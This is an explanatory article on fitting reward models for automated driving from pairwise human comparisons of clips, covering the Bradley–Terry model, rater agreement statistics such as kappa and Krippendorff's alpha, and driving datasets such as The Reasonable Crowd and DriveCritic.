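# Rater agreement in pairwise comparisons of driving clips, and how inconsistent labels distort the learned reward

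## From two driving clips to a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In automated driving, training adjusts the policy, the rule by which the car chooses its next action, such as braking or moving into the left lane. Engineers can write the reward by hand as a sum of bonuses for progress and penalties for collisions, but good driving is hard to put into a formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to reward functions from earlier research and found flaws in nearly all of them.

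The alternative is to learn the reward from people's judgements. A rater watches two clips of a car driving, each a few seconds long, and says which is better. The recorded answer is a label. A learning algorithm uses many labels to fit a reward model, a function that scores any clip, with higher scores for clips that raters tend to prefer. The policy then trains on those scores. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

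The modern method of learning a reward function from compared clips comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. They wanted to handle tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write it down, and they found that in some domains people compare clips more easily than they score them. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried. With about an hour of feedback, they also taught a program to drive with the flow of traffic, which they had no obvious formula for.

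### The lane-change study

In an early use of the procedure for driving decisions, Wang, Liu, Wang and Xiong (2024) applied it to lane changing in SUMO, a traffic simulator. They first trained a policy on a hand-written reward, with minus 1 for each lane change, minus 10 for a collision, and a further term for efficient speed. At each step the policy picks one of five actions (move left, move right, keep the lane, accelerate, brake), while a standard car-following model keeps the car from running into the vehicle ahead. They wanted this pre-training to produce a car that changes lanes more or less normally, in no particular style.

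The clips come from two settings. In the first, the car enters a 600-metre urban road at 40 km/h, with a stationary vehicle in its lane 180 metres along. In the second, it travels at 80 to 120 km/h on a one-kilometre road among vehicles that never exceed 72 km/h or leave their lanes. The clips last 5 seconds in the first setting and 8 seconds in the second.

The authors then collected 6,000 sets of clips of the pre-trained policy changing lanes, with the matching vehicle and lane data. They showed the clips to people who favoured either conservative or aggressive driving. Each label consists of the data for the two clips and the rater's choice. If a rater marked two clips as incomparable, the authors left that pair out of the training data. Raters also tended to avoid labelling abnormal lane changes and likely collisions.

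The number of pairs lost this way is unknown. For a sense of scale, in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, a 2025 drone study, one person saw 1,064 comparisons and answered "I can't tell" on 64 of them, or 6%. Christiano and colleagues also dropped incomparable pairs but kept ties, counting each tie as half a vote for each clip.

Wang and colleagues next fitted one reward model for each style. Each model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It was very small, with a hidden layer of eight units. Finally, they retrained the policy with the reward model in place of the hand-written reward. They froze all but the last two layers of the policy's network so that the car would learn a style without losing its ability to drive.

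They judged each policy by its distance to the vehicle ahead when it started a lane change, over 1,000 simulated runs per policy. With the stationary obstacle, the aggressive policy made 49.1% more lane changes within 40 metres than the pre-trained one, and the conservative policy made 6.7% more beyond 40 metres. In moving traffic the figures were 27.4% and 35.5%. The labels steered both policies in the intended direction, but by very uneven amounts. Because the 40-metre threshold came from the raters' labels, this tests whether the policies learned one habit visible in those labels, not whether the raters would have liked the resulting drives.

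### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To turn choices into numbers, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. Let R(A) be the reward of clip A, the sum of the rewards for each moment in it, and let the reward gap be R(A) − R(B). Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

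The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two clips' rewards. A gap of 0 gives each clip an even chance of winning. If clip A has a reward of 3 and clip B a reward of 2, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. With a gap of 2, A wins 88% of the time. Rewards of 103 and 102 would give the same 73% because the prediction depends only on the gap, so the labels cannot determine the zero point of the scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the fitted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

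Fitting means choosing the reward function under which the actual labels come out as probable as possible. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is

loss = −log P(the choice that the rater made),

and which the algorithm adds up over all labels. A confident prediction costs little if the rater agrees with it and a great deal otherwise.

| Reward gap | Chance of preferring the higher-reward clip | Loss if the rater picks it | Loss if the rater picks the other | Chance that two independent labels contradict each other |
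|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 9% |

Suppose one pair has 100 labels, 73 for clip A and 27 for clip B. A reward model that sets the gap between the clips' rewards at 0 has an average loss of 0.69 per label. The average falls to 0.58 at a gap of 1, then rises to 0.67 at a gap of 2, because the loss on the 27 labels for clip B grows by more than the loss on the other 73 shrinks. The loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), or 0.99, so the fitted gap reflects how lopsided the labels were. Real datasets seldom hold 100 labels for one pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence from many similar clips.

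A reward model can fit the labels well and still not lead to good driving. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that developers train the reward model to predict people's choices but then rely on it for the quality of the policy.

The lane-change study uses the cross-entropy loss but, as described, not quite the Bradley–Terry model. Its network is a classifier with two outputs, "preferred" and "not preferred". For raters who favoured conservative driving, a conservative clip is labelled 1 and an aggressive clip 0, and the labels are reversed for the other raters. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) defend this general kind of classifier for language models. They argue that a reward model only has to put the options in the right order, and that a classifier's scores can do this as well as Bradley–Terry rewards can.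 The argument is strongest where the system picks the best of several finished options. A driving policy has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss, so the spacing of the rewards matters as well as their order.

Sorting clips into winners and losers can also make a consistent rater look inconsistent. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that this method ignores the fact that a clip's label may depend on its opponent. For example, an aggressive rater who always prefers the later lane change will choose a change begun 35 metres from the car ahead over one begun at 60 metres, but will choose one begun at 20 metres over both. A classifier trained on these wins and losses receives the 35-metre clip once as "preferred" and once as "not preferred", an apparent contradiction. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem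 because it can place the three clips in order on one scale.

Later driving work has mostly kept the 2017 method. Muslimani and colleagues report that most methods for learning rewards from comparisons follow it closely. In an experiment similar to the lane-change study, they learned separate aggressive and timid reward models for the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 from 118 comparisons. With the cross-entropy loss, the aggressive model gave overtaking a weight of 1.4 and collisions a penalty near zero. The timid model gave overtaking no weight and collisions a penalty of 0.8. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses the same preference and loss formulas as above, but asks raters which of two drives was more ethically appropriate. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), a labeller judges simulated driving at intersections and U-turns in three separate runs,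 for task completion, safety and overall preference, with a new random order each time. The separation is meant to keep one kind of answer from influencing the next.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the lane-change work but use a different reward. They reward a planned path for staying close to a recorded path in the desired style, and do not fit a reward model to comparisons.

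### Contradictions that the model expects

The last column of the table implies that attentive raters can contradict each other even if they share exactly the same reward function. Suppose two such raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. On a pair with a gap of 1, each has a 73% chance of choosing the better clip, so they give opposite answers 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 39% of the time. One rater who answered the same question twice, with no memory of the first answer, would reverse it just as often. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, calls a rater modeled this way a "stochastic teacher". Contradictory labels therefore don't prove that raters were careless. The model predicts them on close pairs, and the algorithm uses the split between the two answers to estimate how large the gap is.

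But the randomness in the formula can have different sources. Individual raters may be unsure and choose inconsistently. Sun and colleagues describe another possibility, in which every rater is consistent. Each rater has a fixed personal bias for each clip, adds it to the clip's true reward, and always picks the clip with the higher total. If the difference between a rater's biases for the two clips follows a logistic distribution across the population, the choices of a randomly drawn rater follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A split of 73 to 27 could thus come from 100 people who are all unsure, or from 73 people who would always choose A and 27 who would always choose B. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases. The difference matters greatly for a policy meant to suit a particular driver, and the only way to tell the cases apart is to show the same rater the same pair again.

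Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, and at a gap of 5 it is 0.7%. People press the wrong button by mistake more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed, without measuring it, that 10% of answers are uniformly random. This changes the predicted chance of picking the better clip to 0.9 times the logistic function plus 0.05. A gap of 1 then gives 71% instead of 73%, a gap of 2 gives 84% instead of 88%, and the probability never exceeds 95%.

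### What the lane-change study leaves unreported

Identifying which of these sources of contradiction is at work requires details of how the clips were rated. Wang and colleagues do not report the number of raters, any repeated judgements of the same pair by one rater or by two, or a statistic for how often labels match. They do not appear to have published a later version that fills these gaps. Fitting a separate reward model for each style was a sensible precaution because it keeps the difference between the two groups out of any single dataset, but it does not address disagreement within a group.

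The nearest substitute for a measure of reliability is how regularly the labels follow the distance at which a lane change began. Aggressive raters preferred lane changes begun less than 40 metres from the vehicle ahead in more than 85% of cases. Conservative raters preferred those begun at more than 40 metres in more than 90% of cases. These figures make it unlikely that the raters were answering at random, but they don't measure reliability, because they compare labels with a distance rather than with other labels.

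The published figure is compatible with very different levels of agreement between raters. Suppose two aggressive raters judge the same pairs, each pair has one clip on either side of the 40-metre line, and each rater follows the rule 85% of the time. If they depart from it on the same pairs, perhaps because the nearer lane change looked dangerous there, they agree on every pair. If they never depart from it on the same pair, they agree on only 70% of pairs. If their departures are independent, they agree on an expected 74.5%.

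Other factors could raise or lower the 85% figure without any change in the raters' reliability. The raters were recruited or sorted by driving style, so the rule partly restates how the groups were formed. The 40-metre line was also chosen after inspecting these same labels. If the percentages are shares of the clips that raters chose, they also depend on how many clips of each kind the pre-trained policy produced. The rule makes no prediction for a pair with both clips on the same side of the line, such as lane changes begun at 20 and 35 metres, so an aggressive rater could reverse their choice on that pair from one day to another without changing the 85%.

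## How agreement between raters is measured

Researchers measure reliability directly by comparing multiple labels for the same clips. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues showed online workers pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic situation and asked which drive was more reasonable. On one pair, 10 of 14 raters chose clip B and 4 chose clip A.

### The vote on one pair

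Pairwise agreement is the chance that two different raters, drawn at random, gave the same answer. If 10 of 14 raters chose B and 4 chose A, there are 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 possible pairs of raters. Both raters chose B in 45 of these pairs, both chose A in 6, and they disagreed in the other 40. Pairwise agreement is therefore (45 + 6)/91, or 0.56. Although 71% of the raters chose B, two drawn at random would disagree 44% of the time.

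Helou and colleagues report the vote margin, which is the difference between the votes for the two clips divided by the total number of votes. If one clip gets 10 votes and the other gets 4, the margin is (10 − 4)/14 = 0.43. The margin ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote.

The two measures are closely linked. If the margin is m, the more popular clip has a share of (1 + m)/2 and the other a share of (1 − m)/2. Two raters from a very large crowd agree if both choose the first or both choose the second, so

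pairwise agreement = ((1 + m)/2)² + ((1 − m)/2)² = (1 + m²)/2.

For the 10–4 vote this gives 0.59 instead of 0.56. The formula is slightly too high because it allows the same rater to come up twice, and raters always agree with themselves. With 14 raters that happens in one draw out of 14. The exact version for n raters is

pairwise agreement = (n(1 + m²)/2 − 1)/(n − 1).

The error is much larger when only a few people judge each pair. Suppose the raters toss coins, so their true pairwise agreement is 0.50. Two raters split 1–1 half the time and match the other half, so the first formula averages 0.75. With three raters it averages 0.67, with five 0.60, and with 14 still 0.54. Margins are also inflated when there are few raters. Three raters who must choose a clip cannot split evenly, so their margin is never below 0.33, and coin-tossing produces an average of 0.50. A dataset with three labels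 per pair will therefore have higher margins than one with 30, even if the raters are equally good.

A single vote among 14 raters is also weak evidence of what a larger group would choose. If each rater chose by tossing a coin, they would split 10–4 or more unevenly 18% of the time.

Other per-pair scores can give different values for the same votes. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to judge each pair of clips of a simulated walking figure. They measured how far the votes were from an even split with a score that also runs from 0 to 1. For two options, the score is (√(1 + m²) − 1)/(√2 − 1), where m is the vote margin. The 10–4 vote scores 0.21, about half its vote margin, so a reported "agreement of 0.4" is hard to interpret without the formula.

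### Kappa and agreement by chance

Raters who answer at random still agree on some items. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a text on medical statistics, considers doctors who decide at random whether a caesarean was appropriate, and say yes 80% of the time. Two such doctors agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced kappa to correct for this:

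kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 if two raters agree as often as chance would produce, 1 if they always agree, and negative if they agree less often than chance. Cohen's version is for two raters and calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each answer. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) has an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into categories 0 and 1. They agree on six. Meg uses category 1 twice and Owen uses it four times, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. Cohen's kappa is (0.60 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.09, which is barely better than chance.

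With driving clips, the chance term depends on how the researcher names the answers. In the earlier example, two aggressive raters each choose the lane change begun nearer to the car ahead on 85% of pairs. They depart from that rule independently, so they agree on 74.5% of pairs. If the researcher assigns the clips to left and right at random and records each answer as "left" or "right", each rater chooses left about half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.49. If the researcher records the same answers as "nearer" or "farther", chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and kappa is 0.

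Both calculations are correct. The left–right version counts the raters' shared preference for late lane changes as agreement. The nearer–farther version excludes that preference, and these two raters have nothing else in common. The left–right version is usually more useful because a reward model is supposed to learn shared preferences.

It also makes the arithmetic simple. If raters must choose a clip and the left–right order is random, chance agreement is 0.50, so

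kappa = 2 × pairwise agreement − 1.

With many raters per pair, a pair with margin m has a pairwise agreement of (1 + m²)/2, and kappa is the average of m² over all pairs. Datasets with the same average margin can therefore have different kappas. If half the pairs are unanimous and half are evenly split, the average margin is 0.50 and kappa is 0.50. If every pair has a margin of 0.50, the average margin is the same but kappa is 0.25.

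Fleiss extended kappa to more than two raters in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971). Every pair of clips needs the same number of raters, but the raters can differ between pairs, which suits a dataset labelled by a changing crowd. Observed agreement is the exact pairwise agreement for each pair of clips, averaged over the dataset. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, with all the answers in the dataset pooled. If every pair split 10–4, with the more popular clip equally often on the left and the right, chance agreement would be 0.5 and Fleiss' kappa would be 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12.

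Because of the pooling, this method gives Meg and Owen 0.05, while Cohen's kappa gives them 0.09. The two methods differ little when the left–right order of the clips is random, unless one rater strongly favours a side. Blackman and Koval (1993) showed that for two categories, Cohen's kappa and three related coefficients are equivalent in large samples under a standard model of rating.

The next table converts between the agreement measures, assuming many raters, random left–right order, no ties, and that raters split in the same proportion on every pair in the dataset. The last column gives the reward gap that the Bradley–Terry model would assign to such a split, log((1 + m)/(1 − m)).

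| Share choosing the more popular clip | Vote margin | Pairwise agreement | Kappa | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 71% | 0.43 | 59% | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 68% | 0.36 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 82% | 0.64 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 90.5% | 0.81 | 2.94 |

Kappa stays close to zero until the majorities are large. An 80% majority on every pair yields a kappa of only 0.36.

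### Missing answers, ties and ordered scales

Real datasets are less tidy than Fleiss' kappa requires. In the examples that Helou and colleagues print, 14 people judged some pairs, 20 judged another and 34 judged others. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this. Its general form is

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Observed disagreement is how much the answers to the same pair of clips differ. Expected disagreement is how much two answers drawn from the whole pool differ, regardless of which pair of clips they belong to. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With complete data and unordered answers, it differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a correction for small samples. Meg and Owen have an alpha of 0.095.

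One of Krippendorff's examples has four observers and twelve items, with 7 of the 48 possible answers missing. One item is dropped because it has only one answer, which can't be compared with anything. The other 40 answers are kept, and each remaining item counts in proportion to its number of answers. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* recommends alpha as the standard measure because it works with any number of observers, with missing data and with several types of scale.

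Alpha and kappa describe whole datasets, though, so they are not useful for a single pair. Alpha for the 10–4 vote alone is exactly 0 because the pair's 14 answers are the entire pool.

The type of scale matters when raters can answer "tie". "First clip", "tie" and "second clip" have a natural order, and two raters who answer "first clip" and "tie" are closer than two who choose opposite clips. The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two answers. This distance is the number of answers in the pool that lie between the two categories, plus half of the answers in each of the two. If raters choose the first and second clip equally often, a disagreement between "first clip" and "tie" counts exactly a quarter as much as a full reversal. In the four-observer example, alpha is 0.743 if the categories are treated as unordered and 0.815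 if they are treated as ordered. The ordinal value is higher because three quarters of the disagreements are between neighbouring categories. Since the same answers give different values, a published alpha needs a note of which version it is.

The shortcut from agreement to kappa also fails when raters can answer with a tie, because it assumes chance agreement of 0.5. If 10% of answers are ties and the rest divide evenly between left and right, chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10² = 0.415. A pairwise agreement of 0.60 then gives a kappa of 0.32, while the shortcut would give 0.20.

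"Cannot tell" is a different answer from "tie". A rater who can't see whether the car signalled has not judged the two clips equally good, so it makes sense to treat the answer as missing. Metcalf and colleagues offered both options and split ties evenly, as Christiano and colleagues had. They discarded a pair if "cannot tell" won the vote.

### Agreement with a majority or an expert

Many researchers report how often raters match a reference label, such as the majority vote or an expert's answer. These percentages are usually higher than pairwise agreement. For the pair of clips where raters split 10–4, 71% of raters match the majority, but 56% of rater pairs agree.

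Suppose raters match the majority on 84% of clip pairs on average, with many raters per pair. If the vote on every clip pair splits 84 to 16, pairwise agreement between raters is 0.84² + 0.16² = 73%. It can be as high as 84%, but only if raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every clip pair. An average majority match of 84% is therefore consistent with kappas from 0.46 to 0.68.

The majority usually includes the vote of the rater being compared with it, which raises the figure further. If three raters choose by coin toss, each matches the majority 75% of the time, because a rater is outvoted only when both of the others choose the opposite clip. The rate falls to 69% with five raters and 58% with 25. A fair comparison excludes the rater's own vote, and raters tossing coins then match the majority 50% of the time.

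Helou and colleagues used a reference of this kind. They fitted a Bradley–Terry score for each drive to all the votes, took the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the correct answer, and found that the median rater matched it 84.1% of the time. Each rater's own votes helped set those scores, which inflates the match rate. The inflation is probably small because they collected about 24 votes per pair and most drives appeared in several pairs, but it would have been serious with three votes per pair.

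An expert label avoids this problem because it does not depend on the raters. But a match with the expert is only as meaningful as the expert's judgement. Like the 40-metre rule, comparison with an expert also does not show how often the raters agree with each other.

### The same rater twice

Within-rater consistency is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. One can correct it for chance in the same way. In an example by Guggenmoos-Holzmann, one clinician interpreted 100 ultrasound scans twice and reached the same conclusion on 88. Chance alone would have produced 69 matches, so kappa is 0.61.

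A repeated comparison should come late enough that the rater has forgotten the first answer, and the two clips should switch sides. A rater who always clicks the left clip appears 100% consistent if the sides stay the same and 0% consistent if they switch.

Comparing this measure with pairwise agreement distinguishes unsure raters from raters with different tastes, which a split vote alone cannot do. In a large crowd that divides 71 to 29, like the 10–4 vote, pairwise agreement is 59% in either case. Raters who see the same pair again repeat their first answer 59% of the time if they are all equally unsure, and every time if each has a firm preference.

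Most crowds fall somewhere in between, and there is a formula for how far. Let each rater have some fixed probability of choosing B on a given pair, and suppose repeated answers are independent. Then

within-rater consistency − pairwise agreement = 2 × the variance of that probability across raters.

If consistency is 80% and pairwise agreement is 65%, the variance is 0.075, so raters' probabilities typically differ from the average by about 27 percentage points. If the two figures are equal, the raters have the same probabilities, and all the disagreement comes from individual raters answering inconsistently. Since a variance cannot be negative, consistency below pairwise agreement suggests a problem such as fatigue, a change of mind between sessions or too small a sample.

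### Comparing one kappa with another

Kappa depends on the clips as well as on the raters. If raters split 95 to 5 on easy pairs and 60 to 40 on hard ones, kappa is 0.81 on the easy pairs and 0.04 on the hard ones. With the same rater behavior, kappa for the whole dataset is 0.66 if 80% of the pairs are easy, 0.43 if half are, and 0.19 if 20% are.

How a research team picks its pairs therefore affects the measured agreement. Metcalf and colleagues followed a common practice and chose pairs for which the predictions of several reward models differed most. These pairs are probably harder than random ones, so a low kappa on them would not show that the raters were poor.

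Discarding ambiguous pairs has the opposite effect. In the dataset with equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, removing the hard ones raises kappa from 0.43 to 0.81. Discarding a smaller share can also matter. In the work by Metcalf and colleagues, "cannot tell" won the vote on up to 27 of the 200 pairs in a round. If the remaining 173 pairs had a kappa of 0.50, and raters forced to choose would have guessed on the other 27, kappa for all 200 would be 0.43. There can be good reasons to leave such pairs out of training, but kappa for the remaining pairs doesn't measure agreement on the original task.

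Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, values up to 0.20 are "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and drew them up to discuss one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. Metcalf and colleagues later used the scale to interpret Fleiss' kappa for comparisons of a simulated figure.

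These terms for kappa can mislead in this setting. Even raters who share one reward function and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly have a kappa of only 0.21, barely "fair", if every pair has a reward gap of 1. For the same crowd, agreement on the three mixtures of easy and hard pairs above would count as "substantial", "moderate" and "slight".

Sampling error can make these labels even less precise. Two raters who agree on 74 of 100 pairs have a kappa of 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.65, which ranges from "fair" to "substantial". Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, corrected earlier formulas that tended to make the interval too wide.

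### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics measure reliability, which is whether other raters, or the same rater on another day, would give the same labels. Highly reliable labels can still be invalid if the raters judged something other than what the researcher meant them to judge.

Helou and colleagues warn that speed is hard to judge from a simulation. Suppose a video makes 110 km/h look like 80. In clip A the car changes lanes at 80 km/h, and in clip B it does so at 110 km/h with too little room. The two speeds look much the same to the raters, and all 14 choose B because it passes the slower traffic sooner. The vote margin is 1 and pairwise agreement is 100%. The raters would probably give the same answers if they saw the clips again next week. Yet most of them might have preferred A as passengers. This error is systematic, meaning that it goes in the same direction each time,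 so another hundred raters watching the same video would repeat it.

Helou and colleagues report that their videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, and that this lowered the quality of the labels. Low agreement can reveal this problem when raters guess differently about an unclear collision, but agreement may stay high if the camera angle hides the collision from everyone.

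Low reliability limits validity. If the 10–4 pair has a correct answer, at least 4 of the 14 raters got it wrong, but we can't tell from the vote whether it was those 4 or the other 10. To find out, we need evidence from outside the labels, such as the car's recorded speed and distances, the raters' estimates of how fast it was going, or the judgements of people who sat in the car.

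## How much raters agree about driving clips

Few studies of driving clips collect enough labels per pair to measure agreement. The best evidence is still *The Reasonable Crowd*, a 2021 study by Helou and colleagues. In it, 65 people compared 1,682 pairs of simulated drives and gave 40,560 labels, about 24 per pair and 620 per rater. Some later datasets have more pairs or more realistic scenes, but most use a single rater or address a different question.

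### The Reasonable Crowd

The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They needed more than 3,000 approved tasks, an approval rating of at least 97% and, by their own account, more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America. They also had to pass a test of easy pairs. Unscreened raters would probably agree with each other less.

The 92 traffic situations take place in sunny weather on two simple maps without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users never react to the car. Much of the driving is poor. The average drive breaks four of the 14 rules used to score it, and about 14% of the pairs contain a collision. The pairs were also selected to vary in difficulty, so the overall level of agreement partly reflects that selection.

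They sorted the pairs by vote margin, as shown in the table below. The values in the third and fourth columns are calculated as if every pair were at the middle of its range.

| Vote margin | Pairs | Raters siding with the majority | Pairwise agreement | Accuracy of a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 180 (11%) | 55% | 50.5% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 146 (9%) | 65% | 54.5% | 65.2% |
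| 0.4 to 0.6 | 325 (19%) | 75% | 62.5% | 75.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 268 (16%) | 85% | 74.5% | 82.7% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 763 (45%) | 95% | 90.5% | 93.3% |

Helou and colleagues don't report pairwise agreement or kappa, but both can be estimated from their counts. Averaged over all 1,682 pairs, pairwise agreement is about 0.75. It would be 0.69 if every pair were at the bottom of its range and 0.82 if every pair were at the top. If the left–right order was random, the corresponding kappas are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.64. Correcting for the limited number of labels per pair lowers the 0.75 estimate only to 0.74.

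Most of the uncertainty comes from the last row, which holds almost half of the pairs. If raters were unanimous on all 763 of those pairs and the other pairs stayed at the middle of their ranges, pairwise agreement would be 0.79.

We can check the estimate against another finding, that the median rater matched the aggregated label on 84.1% of pairs. Two independent raters with that accuracy on every pair would agree 0.841² + 0.159² = 73% of the time. The true figure should be somewhat higher because some pairs are much easier than others. The table also implies that raters side with the majority 82.7% of the time on average, which is close to 84.1%. This comparison is loose because 82.7% is an average over labels and 84.1% is a median over raters, but both checks support an agreement rate of roughly three in four.

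### Why a model does worse on divided pairs

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Helou and colleagues trained it to predict the better drive in a pair from how badly each drive broke the 14 rules. Its accuracy rises from 60.9% on the most divided pairs to 93.3% on the least divided. Individual raters also do worse on the more divided pairs. In four of the five rows, the forest's accuracy is within three percentage points of the calculated share of raters who side with the majority.

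On the most divided pairs, the "correct" answer is uncertain. Suppose 55% of all eligible raters would prefer clip A. In a sample of 24 labels, most would still favour clip B about a quarter of the time, so even a model that matched the true preferences would often be marked wrong.

The forest was also less confident where the raters were divided. Its confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with the vote margin, even though Helou and colleagues trained it only on which drive won, not by how much. The splits therefore depend on the clips, and to a fair extent on measurable things such as clearance and speed, so careless clicking spread evenly over the dataset can't fully explain them.

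The forest was right on 82.3% of all pairs, which is higher than the estimated pairwise agreement of 75%. This may seem impossible if agreement between people limits what a model can learn from them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and treats their pairwise agreement of 71.4% (Fleiss' kappa 0.428) as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels.

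Pairwise agreement between raters helps show how noisy the labels are, but a model's accuracy can exceed it. Two raters can disagree because either of them departs from the majority, while a model can side with the majority every time. On the Reasonable Crowd pairs, a model that always picked the more popular drive would match about 83% of individual labels and 100% of majority votes.

Agreement on the research reports ranged from a kappa of 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation, so screened raters seem to agree about simulated driving roughly as well as experts agree about reports on law.

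### Votes on individual pairs

Helou and colleagues also print the votes for several example pairs. The table gives the exact pairwise agreement for six of them.

| Choice between the two drives | Votes | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes to stay clear of pedestrians beside the road, or passing closer to them | 0–14 | 100% |
| Passing much too close to a vehicle on the right, or briefly crossing to the wrong side of the road | 0–14 | 100% |
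| Passing close to a pedestrian on the road, or leaving more room but driving much faster | 33–1 | 94% |
| Hitting a vehicle, or hitting a pedestrian | 29–5 | 74% |
| Leaving too little room on the right, or on the left | 11–3 | 64% |
| Two ways of driving near pedestrians on a crosswalk | 13–7 | 52% |

Raters do not always agree more when the stakes are higher. All 14 raters forgave a brief trip onto the wrong side of the road, but 5 of 34 chose the drive that hit a pedestrian over the one that hit a vehicle. Some of the five may not have seen what happened, because the videos did not always show collisions clearly.

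Helou and colleagues describe only the first row as a lane change. The raters unanimously rejected it, apparently because they found it too cautious, but one example can't represent lane changes in general. The dataset must contain many more, since "stay in lane" was one of the rules the car broke most often, and even a legal crossing of a lane boundary counts as a violation. Helou and colleagues do not report agreement separately for pairs with lane changes.

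### Expert labels without a second opinion

Newer datasets use real traffic scenes and more experienced raters. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the path a human driver followed over the next four seconds of a recorded scene with a computer-generated alternative. The paper's main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, refined a written guideline along the way, and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. This probably made the labels more consistent, but with only one rater, the dataset contains no information about agreement between people.

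The test pairs come in two types. In 663 pairs, one path gets further but strays from the centre of its lane, while the other keeps to its lane but makes less progress. The author preferred the human path in 608 of these pairs (91.7%). In the other 503 pairs, the paths differ only in progress, and the human path is always the slower one. The author preferred the human path in 304 of these pairs (60.4%).

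Song and colleagues conclude that the lane-against-progress pairs are comparatively unambiguous and the progress-only pairs are ambiguous. The percentages alone can't establish this, because they measure how often the human driver won. A rater might prefer the slower path whenever a pedestrian is near the road and the faster path otherwise. If pedestrians were near the road in 60% of the scenes, the human driver would win 60% of the pairs, even though the rater found none of them ambiguous.

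The progress-only labels do appear to follow rules. When Song and colleagues gave the AI model GPT-5 instructions based on the author's guideline for these pairs, it matched 82% of the author's answers. A second person with the same instructions might match them about as often, but this hasn't been tested.

The 4,564 training pairs are less reliable. Song and colleagues labelled the human path as the winner in every lane-against-progress pair and used GPT-5 to label the rest. If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, the automatic rule mislabels about 8% of lane-against-progress pairs. These errors are systematic because they always favour the human driver, and they would not show up as disagreement.

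Waymo, the robotaxi company, had raters score possible paths instead of comparing them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings of rare and difficult traffic situations, each 20 seconds long. For each scene, trained raters select three possible five-second paths, at least one of them good, and score them from 0 to 10.

Every path starts with 10 points. A rater deducts 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The deductions add up, and raters can subtract more if a path has several faults.

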